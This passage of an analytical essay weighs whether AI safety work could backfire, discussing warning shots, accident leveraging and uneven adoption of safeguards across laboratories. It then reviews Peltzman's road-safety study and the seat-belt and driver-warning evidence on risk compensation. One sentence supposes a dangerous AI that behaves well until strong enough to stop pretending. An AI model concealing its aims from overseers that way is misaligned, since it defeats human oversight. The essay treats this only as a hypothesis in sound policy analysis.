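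The risk could also end. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress and assumes that the danger ends with it, for example because an AI that outperforms top experts and is still under control can help align its successors. In the model, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Suppose the chance of catastrophe over the whole period would otherwise be 75%. One extra year of research beforehand would cut it to about 39%, if developers then advanced at the same pace as they would have without it. If two further years each did as much, the chance would fall to about 6%. The 0.36 is an input to the model, not a measurement, but the example shows how safety work could make a catastrophe much less likely to ever happen, rather than merely postpone a certain one.

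The worse a late failure would be than an early one, the further the risk has to fall for safety work to help. Suppose that without safety work, AI fails early, does 1 unit of damage, and poses no further danger. With safety work, AI doesn't fail early, but it has a probability p of failing late and doing 10 units of damage. The expected damage is 1 without safety work and 10p with it, so safety work helps whenever p is below 0.1. If the late failure is certain, safety work makes the expected damage ten times as great.

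p may not be that low. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that industry leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned chances of an AI catastrophe of about 10–25%. Those are rough guesses and far below 100%, but they are not below the break-even point. Someone who accepted the other assumptions in the example could reject the premise that failure is certain and still conclude that safety work did harm.

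Two of the three philosophers, Cappelen and Hawthorne, no longer need that premise. In 2025 they were debating a later paper, written with Simon Goldstein, about how humanity might survive advanced AI. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objected that they had not shown that very powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, replied that none of their points proved that alignment would fail, and that they meant only to lower the estimated chance of success. They also accepted another critic's point that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, because they may have missed some ways to survive, but they doubted that it overstated the risk by much.

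### Whether a small disaster prevents a large one

The example above assumes that an early failure ends the danger. This is its most doubtful assumption, because a climber who falls from four feet may start climbing again.

Let r be the probability that the late failure still happens after an early one. The expected damage without safety work is then 1 + 10r, so safety work helps whenever p is below 0.1 + r.

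| Chance that a late failure still follows an early one (r) | Safety work helps if it leaves the chance of a late failure (p) below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% |
| more than 90% | any value |

At a p of 25%, the top of the range from the company leaders, safety work helps if r is more than 15%.

The value of r matters more as the late failure becomes deadlier relative to the early one. If the early failure kills 10,000 people and the late one kills all 8 billion, the 0.1 in the formula becomes about one in 800,000. The early deaths then hardly affect the result, which depends almost entirely on whether a small disaster or safety work does more to reduce the chance of extinction.

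Cappelen and colleagues discuss learning from failure mainly as an objection to their own argument. A climber who breaks her ankle may learn more than one who gets a bruise, so a larger first failure could be more useful. They reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, by letting the climber get higher before she falls, it makes every climb worse. But this reply assumes that we can keep refusing safety measures. After a small AI accident, developers will usually try to fix the fault and carry on, and the repair is itself a safety measure that delays the next failure until the system can do more damage. The early failure won't reduce the final danger by much unless it makes people stop.

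Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make that link explicit in a later paper. They argue, as Sterri and Skjelbred explain in *Automation and Its Discontents*, that preventing accidents may reduce the chance of a ban on research that makes AI more capable, because a complacent public is unlikely to support one before it sees serious harm. People in AI safety call such an early accident a "warning shot". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose "accident leveraging", using an accident or a near miss to win support for a ban.

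Sterri and Skjelbred find the backfire argument compelling but doubt that warning shots will lead to effective action in time. If an AI kills a few people, the companies that profit from it can call the cause a technical glitch and fix it. After a disaster that causes extinction or comes close, it may be too late to do anything. A useful warning would have to fall between these extremes, and it may never come, because a dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. They also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for an uncertain later benefit. They propose instead using anger at rapid job losses to build a movement for a ban. But policies that soften the effects of automation could then backfire by making workers less likely to mobilise, so this strategy might mean opposing those policies.

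Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents. They want people to be ready to push for a ban when an accident happens. This position is much easier to defend. It is compatible with doing everything possible to prevent accidents, so it no longer gives anyone a reason to withhold safety work.

Other writers also doubt that a shock would lead to good policy. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* points to the COVID pandemic, which most people think governments handled badly, and suggests that the response to an AI disaster could be minimal or could backfire. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls it a fantasy to expect easy support after a small disaster. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes how an accident might even increase investment in AI, if people concluded they needed more AI to protect themselves.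 It also notes that governments in a crisis often choose policies that are ready and look easy, so advocates need to prepare a proposal in advance.

If these writers are right, r is high and we would lose few lessons by preventing early failures. None of them has a way to measure r. Past disasters can show how governments reacted to other technologies, but r also depends on how long a ban would last and whether every country with advanced AI would join it.

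### When only careful laboratories adopt safeguards

A separate argument, from 2026, doesn't need a certain failure or a useful accident. It concerns which laboratories use the results of safety research, and it has four premises:

- Laboratories with more capable AI improve it faster than those with less capable AI.
- Cautious laboratories, which hold themselves to higher safety standards, develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
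- Reckless laboratories are more likely to cause human extinction.
- Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious laboratories will adopt more of the safeguards that researchers invent than reckless laboratories will.

Each new safeguard then slows the cautious laboratories while the reckless ones carry on. A small lead grows because it attracts investment and because better AI helps build the next generation. The author concludes that strong safety research combined with weak governance is likely to produce a more reckless leading laboratory than any other combination would.

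These safeguards hold back whoever uses them, which is almost the reverse of the climber's problem, where chalk takes the climber higher. One safeguard is unlikely to both hold a company back and take it further, so critics can't simply add the two arguments together.

The author believes that caution slows a laboratory down, but regards this as perhaps the weakest of the four premises. Safety tests use computing power, and a model that fails one may need retraining. Investors may prefer a company that spends the money on capability, and a cautious company may turn down profitable contracts. The author's example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, after which Anthropic was designated a supply chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products. But the author admits that the top laboratories have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes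 to safety. Caution can also be profitable where customers want a safe product, as with the self-driving cars in Jensen and colleagues' model.

The claim that a lead tends to grow is plausible if AI increasingly does the work of improving AI, but rivals can catch up by copying methods or hiring the people who know them. The claim that reckless laboratories are more dangerous is harder to dispute, because they release systems with fewer protections against misuse and use those systems internally without enough evidence that the systems are aligned.

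Companies adopt some safeguards more evenly than others. Sterri and Skjelbred note that training models on human feedback has arguably been crucial to their commercial success. Even a reckless company will adopt such a profitable technique, so a cautious company that uses it isn't put at a disadvantage. The technique may speed up AI as a whole, but that is a different objection. The uneven-adoption argument is strongest for safeguards that are expensive and that customers don't notice.

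Even if all four premises are true, a more reckless leader doesn't necessarily increase the danger. Suppose a cautious laboratory and a reckless one are competing, and only the winner can cause a catastrophe. A new safeguard halves the risk from any laboratory that adopts it.

| | Chance that the cautious laboratory wins | Risk if it wins | Risk if the reckless laboratory wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
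| No new safeguard | 60% | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Only the cautious laboratory adopts it and loses a little ground | 55% | 2.5% | 20% | 10.4% |
| Only the cautious laboratory adopts it and loses a lot of ground | 40% | 2.5% | 20% | 13% |
| The law makes both adopt it | 60% | 2.5% | 10% | 5.5% |

If a safeguard slows the cautious laboratory slightly, the reckless one is more likely to win, but the total risk still falls. The safeguard does net harm only if the cautious laboratory's chance of winning drops below about 51%. Nobody knows how much a real safeguard would slow a laboratory down.

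The last row shows why the author recommends spending more on lobbying, advocacy and policy, ideally without cutting research budgets. If money is short, the author would move some of it from research to policy. The same safeguard that could raise the risk to 13% without a law halves the risk when a law requires it, although somebody has to invent the safeguard before a government can require it.

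## Peltzman's study of national road deaths and the attempts to repeat it

The models above don't show how large the offset is in practice, so it has to be measured. The best-known attempt is still Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of American road deaths. Other researchers repeated it over the next two decades, and most got a different result.

### The 1975 study

In the mid to late 1960s the US government began to require safety devices in new cars. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, windscreens that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Manufacturers had to fit these devices, but the rules didn't require anyone to fasten a belt.

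Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* summarised engineers' earlier estimates, which implied that yearly road deaths would be 20% higher without these devices. The direct effect of the devices should therefore have been to cut deaths by about 17%.

To find the rules' actual effect, Peltzman had to estimate how many people would have died without them. He fitted equations to annual figures for 1947 to 1965, before the rules took effect, relating death rates to income, the cost of an accident, alcohol consumption, driving speed, the proportion of young people and a long-term trend. He then put the values for 1966 to 1972 into the equations and compared the projected death rates with the real ones. The two were about the same, whereas the real rates should have been well below the projected ones if the engineers were right. He also compared states with one another.

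Peltzman came to his explanation after seeing the result. He told Chicago Booth Review that he had asked his research assistant to estimate the benefit of the regulations, and the assistant couldn't find any. They saw a pattern of more accidents that were less harmful on average only when they looked further. His study concluded that the offset was "virtually complete". He found that the rules had saved some car occupants, but that more pedestrians had died and there had been more non-fatal accidents.

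Pedestrian deaths can be used to check this explanation. In the imaginary country from earlier, 35,000 occupants and 5,000 non-occupants die each year. If the devices alone would cut the total to about 33,300, crashes have to rise by 20% to bring it back to 40,000. A padded dashboard doesn't protect pedestrians, so non-occupant deaths should rise by the full 20%, to 6,000, while occupant deaths fall by only 3%, to 34,000. A complete offset should therefore cause a large rise in pedestrian deaths, and much of the later argument was about whether that rise had occurred.

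### What Peltzman did not find

Peltzman's offset share of about 1 means that the rules achieved roughly nothing, not that seat belts kill more people than they save. (In the interview he recalled that driver deaths were unchanged. The article's claim was about all road deaths, with some occupants saved.)

The result Peltzman put forward "most confidently" was that regulation had not affected the death rate. He was less confident of his explanation, which was reckless driving. In the version that the American Enterprise Institute published in December 1975, he described the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

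The study barely tested seat belts, because most Americans didn't wear them. About 14% did from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, according to figures on Evans's website, Science Serving Society. The first state law requiring belt use, New York's, took effect only in December 1984. If a belt cuts the risk of death by 45% and 14% of people wear one, belts reduce occupant deaths by about 6%. Most of the 17% must therefore have come from the other devices, unless the engineers assumed that far more people wore belts.

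That makes a complete offset harder to believe. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* cites no case of road users measurably changing their behaviour in response to a safety change they couldn't see. Drivers may have had a general sense that new cars were safer, but they would have had to respond to it very strongly to cancel the whole benefit.

The economist David Henderson attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results. He writes in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* that Peltzman was asking whether the law had met its goal of reducing deaths and injuries, not whether its benefits, including any time drivers saved, exceeded its costs.

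### The critics rerun the numbers

*Business Week* had covered Peltzman's work by June 1975, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), and the rebuttals began the following year.

*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976) pairs criticism by H. C. Joksch with a reply by Peltzman. Joksch reconstructed the equations for the national figures and found them unstable. A small change in the data or the variables gives quite different estimates, so the equations are no use for projecting what would have happened. Joksch also found that some of the variables were correlated. If income and driving speeds rise together for twenty years, for instance, researchers can't tell from the figures which of them affected the death rate, and the projection goes wrong once the two stop rising together.

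Joksch also complained that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. According to Joksch, Peltzman's comparison of states and his comparison of years gave conflicting results for several factors, and his conclusions about young drivers didn't match their accident record. Joksch built a mock model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily such models mislead.

The safety researcher Leon Robertson objected to the use of national death rates in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977). These rates combine deaths involving cars with the new devices, older cars without them, and motorcycles. If more people take up motorcycling, more motorcyclists will die even if car drivers behave as before, and an analyst who uses only totals may wrongly attribute those deaths to the safer cars. Robertson also rejected some of Peltzman's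 proxies, which were measurable quantities used in place of unmeasured ones, such as how intensely people drove. When he allowed for the types of vehicle involved and dropped the proxies he thought misleading, he found that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrian deaths, which would have to rise greatly for a complete offset.

Peltzman replied to Robertson too, but economists and policy researchers who took Peltzman's theory seriously made further criticisms. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that his result was sensitive to reasonable changes in the model. They estimated that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset in the national figures, so Peltzman may well have been right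 that drivers respond. But the engineering effects appeared to "swamp" the response, which means an offset share well below 1.

The most awkward result for Peltzman came from Garbacz (1985), *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, which kept his basic model but used richer data. Garbacz found that safety laws had been important in reducing deaths, and saw little or no evidence of an offset. If better data can overturn Peltzman's result with the same basic model, his original data were probably not good enough to support it.

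### Counting vehicles instead of years

Robertson had meanwhile stopped relying on national totals. For *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), he used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. He compared deaths per 100 million miles travelled for vehicles that were and weren't subject to the federal standards, adjusting for the type and age of vehicle. Occupants of the regulated cars died much less often. Those cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, although Peltzman's theory implies that they should have been involved in more.

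Robertson estimated that the standards had prevented some 37,000 deaths in those four years. Between 43,000 and 54,000 people died on American roads each year in that era, according to *Unemployment and Highway Fatalities* (Leigh and Waldon, 1991). By these figures, deaths would have been roughly 17–22% higher without the standards, which is consistent with the 20% given by the engineers whose figures Peltzman doubted.

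The main weakness of this study is that the regulated cars were newer. The federal rules applied from the 1968 model year, so in 1975 the youngest cars built before them were about seven or eight years old, and in 1978 the oldest cars built under them were about ten. Robertson was mostly comparing newer cars with older ones, and had to rely on a statistical adjustment to separate the effect of the rules from that of age. People who drive old cars may also differ from people who drive new ones.

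Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, object more broadly that studies based on crash records leave out all the trips that didn't end in a crash. Robertson's use of miles travelled deals with part of that problem, since safe trips count towards the mileage, but it doesn't account for who chose to drive which car.

In a 1984 rebuttal, *Automobile safety regulation*, Robertson changed the model and added data. His estimate of deaths prevented rose to about 45,000 for 1975–78, and was 105,000 for 1975–82. The extra years help because some regulated cars were also quite old by 1982. He later estimated that car-safety measures had prevented millions of deaths, which even some supporters of regulation found too high. ISHN's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* quotes Farmer of the Insurance Institute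 for Highway Safety, which favours strong safety measures. Farmer thought Robertson had made too many assumptions over too long a period.

Not every later study contradicted Peltzman. Leigh and Waldon list a 1987 study in which Zlatoper found that safety features were associated with more deaths. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, used data from 2,627 US counties in 1970 and 1980, controlled for more factors than earlier researchers had, and found no significant effect of the device rules in either year. Keeler took this as some support for the offset hypothesis. That support is weak, because noisy data can keep a real effect from reaching significance.

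### Adams compares countries

In Britain the argument was instead about a law requiring people to wear seat belts. Adams (1981), in *The Efficacy of Seat-Belt Legislation*, compared road deaths in 18 countries that together had more than 80% of the world's cars. Deaths fell substantially in most of these countries after the 1973 oil crisis, and they fell more in those without belt laws. In the countries with such laws, more people wore belts, but total deaths did not fall to match. In a 1982 version, Adams proposed that protecting car occupants from the consequences of bad driving encourages bad driving.

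This goes further than Peltzman, because it implies that belt laws increased deaths, if the countries without laws show what would have happened in the others. Similarly, the Isles report used the experience of eight countries to predict that a British belt law would increase deaths among car occupants by 2.3%, according to Wikipedia.

But countries without belt laws are a poor guide to what would have happened in the other countries if they hadn't passed theirs, because the oil crisis also affected road deaths. The United States had no belt law in the 1970s, but in 1974 it introduced a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* notes that crash and death rates fell then even on roads where the limit hadn't changed. Such a fall makes the record of countries without belt laws look better for reasons unrelated to belts.

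Belt laws could also save fewer lives than expected without making anybody drive worse. *Seat Belt Laws* (1979) gives several reasons, the main one being that the people most likely to crash are the least likely to start wearing a belt. Suppose a law raises belt-wearing from 20% to 80% of drivers. If all drivers were equally likely to crash, and belts cut the risk of death by 45%, driver deaths would fall by about 30%. If instead the original wearers had only 10% of the serious crashes, and the 20% who still refuse had 40%, deaths would fall by about 24%, even though nobody drove differently. Some of the new wearers also fastened their belts incorrectly, and unbelted passengers in the back could be thrown into belted people in the front.

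Britain introduced its seat belt law in 1983, which tested the forecasts. Mackay's *Legislation for Seat Belt Use In Britain* (1984) reported 20% fewer casualties among people in the front seats. A government review, drawing on the work of two statisticians at the London School of Economics, found large reductions in the total number of people killed or seriously injured in the first 23 months, according to Commercial Motor's *Trial Goes Full Circle*. Adams remained a prominent dissenter.

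Mackay's figures showed a rise in casualties among rear passengers, pedestrians and motorcyclists, none of whom the law covered. Mackay attributed this to the season and concluded that 20% was probably an underestimate. Someone who already believed Adams could take the same rise as evidence that belted drivers were hitting more people. A simple before-and-after comparison can't show which explanation is right.

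### Why the same figures supported opposite answers

The American rules applied to the whole country at once, so no part of it could serve as a comparison. The result therefore depended on a projection of the death rate without the rules, and a small change in that projection can reverse it. Suppose the death rate per mile is 100 just before the rules and 75 seven years later.

| Yearly fall in the death rate that would have happened anyway | Projected rate after seven years | Apparent effect of the rules |
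|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 90 | 17% fewer deaths |
| 3% | 81 | 7% fewer deaths |
| 4% | 75 | none |
| 5% | 70 | 7% more deaths |

The first row matches the engineers' estimate and the third matches Peltzman's. Their annual rates of decline differ by only two and a half percentage points. Maheshri and Winston put the average fall in the US death rate from 1920 to 2010 at 3% a year, which lies between the two, but nobody knows whether the late 1960s would have been average.

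The death rate also varies a good deal from year to year. Evans looked at 67 consecutive yearly changes in the American rate per distance travelled. Science Serving Society reports that 51 were falls and 16 were rises, with a largest rise of 8.4% and seven falls of more than 10%. If yearly changes typically differ from the average by five percentage points, independently of one another, a trend fitted to 1947–65 and extended for seven years will typically be wrong by about 16%, which is about as large as the whole effect in dispute. Adding variables such as income can reduce the error, but only if they are the right variables and keep affecting deaths in the same way as before.

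Evans found no sign of a sudden drop in American deaths per registered vehicle after the 1966 safety act or any other major vehicle-safety law, as Science Serving Society also records. Peltzman's supporters could cite this, but the laws could have saved lives without causing a sudden drop. In Leigh and Waldon's data for the late 1970s, new cars made up only about a tenth of registrations in a year. Safety devices spreading through the fleet that slowly would make the death rate fall a little faster for many years, which is hard to distinguish from an existing downward trend.

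The choice of variables can even change the sign of an effect. Leigh and Waldon found that higher unemployment went with more deaths when they held miles driven constant, perhaps because stress makes people drive worse. Without that adjustment, it went with fewer deaths, because people drove less. Both results are correct, but the first is about deaths for a given amount of driving and the second is about total deaths. Researchers who tested Peltzman's theory often measured safety features by the share of cars that were new. People buy more new cars when the economy is doing well, so these researchers could easily mistake an effect of the economy for an effect of the safety features.

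Maheshri and Winston think aggregate figures can give credible answers when a policy varies for reasons unrelated to risk. Peltzman's single national series had no such variation, so later researchers turned to American states that passed seat belt laws in different years.

In the 2016 Chicago Booth Review interview, Peltzman called the study "primitive" and said that if an undergraduate handed it in as a term paper, he would ask her to redo it. He still thought he had given a provocative answer to a good question, and said that his critics accepted the basic theory of an offset and argued only about its size. That is fair to Crandall and Graham but less so to Robertson, who rejected the theory of driver behaviour as well as the numbers.

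## Crash tests and observations of how people drive

Peltzman and his critics argued over national totals, which depend on both how many crashes people have and how deadly they are. Other researchers measured the two separately. Crash tests and records of real crashes can show how much a belt protects someone in a crash, which is the direct effect. Watching people drive can show whether they take more risks once they wear a belt.

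### How well a belt works in a crash

In a crash test, engineers run a car into a barrier and record the forces on a dummy. They can repeat the same crash with and without a seat belt, which nobody can do with real people. But researchers then have to convert those forces into a risk of death, and use a few standard impacts to represent every crash on the road.

Maheshri and Winston say the estimate that belts cut the risk of death by about 45% comes from such tests, and they cite Lave and Weber's 1970 paper for it. The Flemish road-safety research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) describes that paper as a cost-benefit analysis of the safety features on 1968 cars. The paper also contains the warning about risk compensation that Peltzman built on.

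The 45% figure that US officials use comes from real crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates it from a national file of fatal crashes, then scales it down because the file overstates how many people were wearing belts. Only survivors can falsely tell the police that they were belted, so the error makes belts look more effective than they are. The agency's figure for drivers of light trucks and vans is 60%.

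People who choose to wear seat belts drive more carefully, which is a problem for studies of real crashes but not for tests with dummies. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) reports that unbelted drivers on a Detroit freeway followed the car in front more closely than belted drivers did. Science Serving Society's *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991) gives seven estimates, from before the US had belt laws, of how much more often unbelted drivers were involved in crashes or traffic violations. The estimates range from 28% to 86% and average 53%. If belted drivers also have milder crashes, they will survive more often whether or not the belt helps.

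Evans (1986), in *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities*, allowed for differences in crash severity by comparing drivers with front passengers in the same car. Suppose 100 drivers and 100 passengers died in a set of crashes where neither wore a belt. In a second set, where only the drivers wore belts, 58 drivers and 100 passengers died. The belts then cut the drivers' risk of death by 42%. If the belted drivers had been more careful and had milder crashes, perhaps only 29 drivers and 50 passengers would have died, but the ratio would be the same.

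Evans made 46 such comparisons, varying the other person's age, seat and belt use. On average, belts cut the risk of death by 41%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Combining this result with NHTSA's earlier review gave 43%. Evans defined this figure as the fall in deaths among unbelted drivers and front passengers if they all buckled up and did "not otherwise change their behavior".

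### Whether belted drivers take more risks

Drivers who wear seat belts already differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups on the road can't show how belts affect driving. A better test is to observe the same population before and after a law makes most people wear belts.

Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, studied drivers in Newfoundland, where a new law raised belt use from 16% to 77%. They compared them with drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law and no change in belt use. They measured how fast people drove, how closely they followed, how small a gap they accepted when turning, and how they responded to yellow lights. The only difference they found was that Newfoundland drivers became slower relative to Nova Scotia drivers on four-lane expressways, which is the opposite of what risk compensation predicts.

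In the first imaginary country described earlier, raising belt use from 16% to 77% would cut total deaths by about a quarter if nobody drove differently. Crashes would have to rise by about 35% to cancel that benefit. If crash risk rises with the square of speed, and only speed changes, traffic would have to go about 16% faster, or roughly 104 km/h on a road where people used to drive at 90. Observers with a comparison group would be unlikely to miss an increase that large, but they could easily miss one of 1 km/h. Lund and Zador therefore went too far in concluding that risk compensation "seems to have no merit" as an explanation of what happens after such laws.

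Results from England were more mixed. Drivers took sharp bends more slowly eight or nine months after the 1983 belt law took effect than they had a year earlier. On straight two-lane roads, women drove faster than before, while men's speeds didn't change.

The best evidence that belts change driving comes from experiments that followed individuals. Deaths in the Netherlands had fallen less than expected after its belt law, and Janssen (1994) investigated why in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*. Habitual non-wearers drove a motorway route twice, once with a belt and once without, and habitual wearers drove it belted. Both groups then made a double lane change and braked in front of a fixed obstacle. Janssen later split the drivers into four groups, promised one a considerable reward for a year without an accident, and tested everyone again at the end of the year.

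According to ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, when the non-wearers were belted they drove faster, followed more closely, changed lanes at higher speed and braked later. Reinhardt-Rutland, in *Seat-belts and behavioural adaptation*, describes the changes in speed and following distance over the year as slight, but asks whether they might keep growing. He suggests that unbelted drivers learn to leave more room because sharp braking throws them towards the dashboard, and that belts prevent this unpleasant experience.

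An earlier experiment fits that idea. Streff (1986), in *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, had psychology students drive a go-kart round a clay track for two sets of 15 laps. He randomly assigned them to wear a harness in both sets, in neither, in only the first, or in only the second. Belted and unbelted groups drove alike, but students who put the harness on for the second set sped up more than the others. Streff concluded that people compensate when they can feel the difference between being belted and not. A belt law gives a whole population that experience at once, although a go-kart on an empty track is a poor guide to how people will respond in traffic. A test-track study cited in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* found no systematic change in speed when drivers put belts on or took them off.

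The Dutch and Canadian results conflict less than they seem to. If the 61% of Newfoundland drivers who started wearing belts each drove 2% faster, average speed would rise by about 1%, which Lund and Zador could hardly have detected. Even if every driver in the first imaginary country drove 2% faster after starting to wear a belt, crashes would rise by about 4% and the offset share would be about 6%.

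*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* reaches a similar view of belt laws, putting the offset share between −20% and 10%. A negative share means that belted drivers become more careful. Evans judged this range from several kinds of evidence rather than calculating it.

### Warnings that change driving in opposite directions

Seat belts may be a weak test of risk compensation, because a driver notices little difference until something goes wrong. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid lists conditions under which drivers should respond more strongly to a safety measure. Better brakes meet three of them, since they are easy to notice, make a crash less likely rather than less harmful, and let the driver gain something by behaving differently.

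Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. An engineering study of past crashes had predicted that fitting these brakes to every car in Germany would prevent 10–15% of severe crashes. According to *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, the taxis with antilock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no overall change. Their drivers seemed to become less cautious on snow and ice. The extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm, but by less than expected.

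Sensors in newer cars let researchers observe far more drivers. Yang, Agarwal and Konana (2025), in *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings*, used sensor data from 195,743 cars that one large manufacturer sold in 2018 and 2019. Some cars had a blind-spot warning, which signals that another vehicle is alongside. Others had more urgent warnings, which sound when the car drifts out of its lane or is about to hit something. Yang and colleagues compared these cars with cars that had neither type of warning, adjusting for car features and driver characteristics.

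| | Hard braking per day | Speeding per day | Trend in speeding for each extra month of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot warning | −6.76% | −9.34% | −0.40% |
| Lane-departure and forward-collision warnings | +5.65% | +5.34% | +0.32% |

The monthly trends come from Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*. Agarwal's explanation for the difference is that drivers react automatically to an urgent alarm and learn nothing from it, while a calmer one gives them time to think. He suggests repeating a lane warning after the event so that the driver can reflect on it. That is a reasonable idea to test, but braking and speeding records can't show what drivers were thinking.

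Hard braking is also an imperfect measure of recklessness, because some of the extra braking may be drivers responding to collision warnings as intended. The increase in speeding is harder to explain that way. Drivers who buy warning systems may also differ from those who don't in ways that age and sex don't capture, but this wouldn't easily explain why the gap in speeding widened with each month of use.

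The word "backfire" in the headline is too strong if it means net harm. New Atlas reports that the urgent warnings together cut collisions by 15% and blind-spot monitoring cut them by 19%. Yang and colleagues calculated that the change in driving took about 1.7% off the benefit of the urgent warnings. If they meant 1.7 percentage points out of the 15, the change offset about 11% of the benefit, and if they meant 1.7% of the benefit, it offset under 2%. With blind-spot warnings, the change in driving added to the benefit, because people drove better and so avoided further collisions.

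Other systems give mixed results too. U.S. DOT (2019) summarises a study that lent people in the Washington area a partly automated car for a month. Driver-assistance features reduced speeding by about 6% but increased distraction, whereas partial automation increased speeding. The journalist Bellon describes an insurance-industry study of 40 Boston-area drivers who chose higher speeds with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows for traffic. The researchers calculated that those speeds would raise the risk of a fatal crash by 10%, but they did not observe such a rise. They said it was still unclear whether the system's faster reactions would offset the added risk.

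### The crashes that are not in the records

Maheshri and Winston argue that neither crash tests nor crash records can show whether a safety device saves lives. A driver's risk of death is the chance of crashing multiplied by the chance of dying in the crash. A crash test sets the chance of crashing at 100% and removes the danger that makes real drivers careful. Crash records leave out trips that ended safely, including those that did so because of the device or the driver's caution.

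The table covers a million drivers over a year and shows how seat belts could look very effective in crash records even as deaths rose.

| | Crashes | Deaths per 1,000 crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belts | 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Belts, driving unchanged | 10,000 | 5.5 | 55 |
| Belts, 20% more crashes | 12,000 | 5.5 | 66 |
| Belts, twice as many crashes | 20,000 | 5.5 | 110 |
| Useless belts, 10,000 extra minor crashes | 20,000 | 5 | 100 |

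In the second, third and fourth rows, a researcher who looked only at crashes would correctly find that belts cut the risk of dying in one by 45%. In the last row, the same researcher would wrongly find that belts are 50% effective. The belts do nothing there, but drivers have many more small bumps, which halves the share of crashes that kill someone.

Evans's method would avoid the second mistake, because if belts were useless, the ratio of driver to passenger deaths would not change. Maheshri and Winston object that his sample is unusual because it relies on people travelling with someone whose belt habits differ from their own. They also say that belted people may die less often only because careful drivers avoid fatal crashes. The first objection is fair, though it is not obvious why a belt should work much better for such people. The second does not apply to a comparison of two people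 in the same crash. They are right, however, that the method cannot detect a rise in the number of crashes.

### Whether such studies are useless for policy

Maheshri and Winston go further, calling the defence that such research is still informative "an empty vessel". They say they cannot find a paper that persuasively explains how non-causal findings could guide expensive safety policies. They also point out that a car that is safer in the laboratory could lead people to drive badly enough to increase total deaths.

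It could, but crashes would have to rise by more than the 82% calculated earlier before seat belts increased driver deaths. No one who has observed drivers using seat belts has found an increase close to that. Janssen's *Behavioral adaptation to road safety measures* describes a framework of this kind, which combines an engineering estimate, the share of people who will use the device and a model of how drivers respond. The framework can't predict exactly how many lives a law will save, but it is good enough to show that seat belts are very unlikely to cause more deaths than they prevent.

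Their main numerical evidence is a table in which estimates of the benefit of seat belts are mostly around 40–60% from crash tests and crash records, but 4–9% from studies of state belt laws. They take this gap as a "stark illustration" of how far the first two methods exaggerate. But the higher range is the benefit to a person who puts on a belt, while the lower range is the benefit to a state that passes a belt law, where some people already wore belts and others still don't.

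Science Serving Society shows how much of the gap this explains. American laws typically raised belt use from about 16% to 45%. If a belt cuts the risk of death by 41% and everyone is equally likely to crash, deaths among the people covered by the laws should fall by about 13%. But the riskiest drivers are the last to buckle up, and allowing for this lowers the expected fall to 9.7%. Four estimates of the actual fall for all the states combined range from 6% to 9%, and people wearing belts less often at night could account for most of the remaining difference. So nearly all of the gap between 41% and 6–9% would exist even if no driver had changed behaviour.

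Maheshri and Winston also note that belt use in the US rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while road deaths fell by only 2%. They say it is hard to identify other changes that could have hidden a larger benefit, but smartphones are an obvious candidate. A simple comparison of two years is also at least as unreliable as Peltzman's projection.

They also argue that belt laws came too early, because many motorists in the 1980s and 1990s found belts enough of a nuisance to outweigh the benefit they saw in them. This part of their case isn't about deaths, so it could be true even of a law that saved thousands of lives.

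Their criticism is much stronger for devices meant to prevent crashes. NHTSA will require automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks by 2029, and Maheshri and Winston say the agency's justification relies on track tests and police crash reports. One simulation they cite estimated that such brakes could cut pedestrians' risk of death by up to 85%, but such a simulation can't show whether drivers will watch the road less once they trust the car to stop. Researchers can measure a seat belt's direct effect among people who crash, but when emergency braking works perfectly there is no crash to record. Sensor data like Yang and colleagues' help because they include trips that end safely, but researchers still have to estimate how many crashes a given amount of speeding or hard braking will cause.

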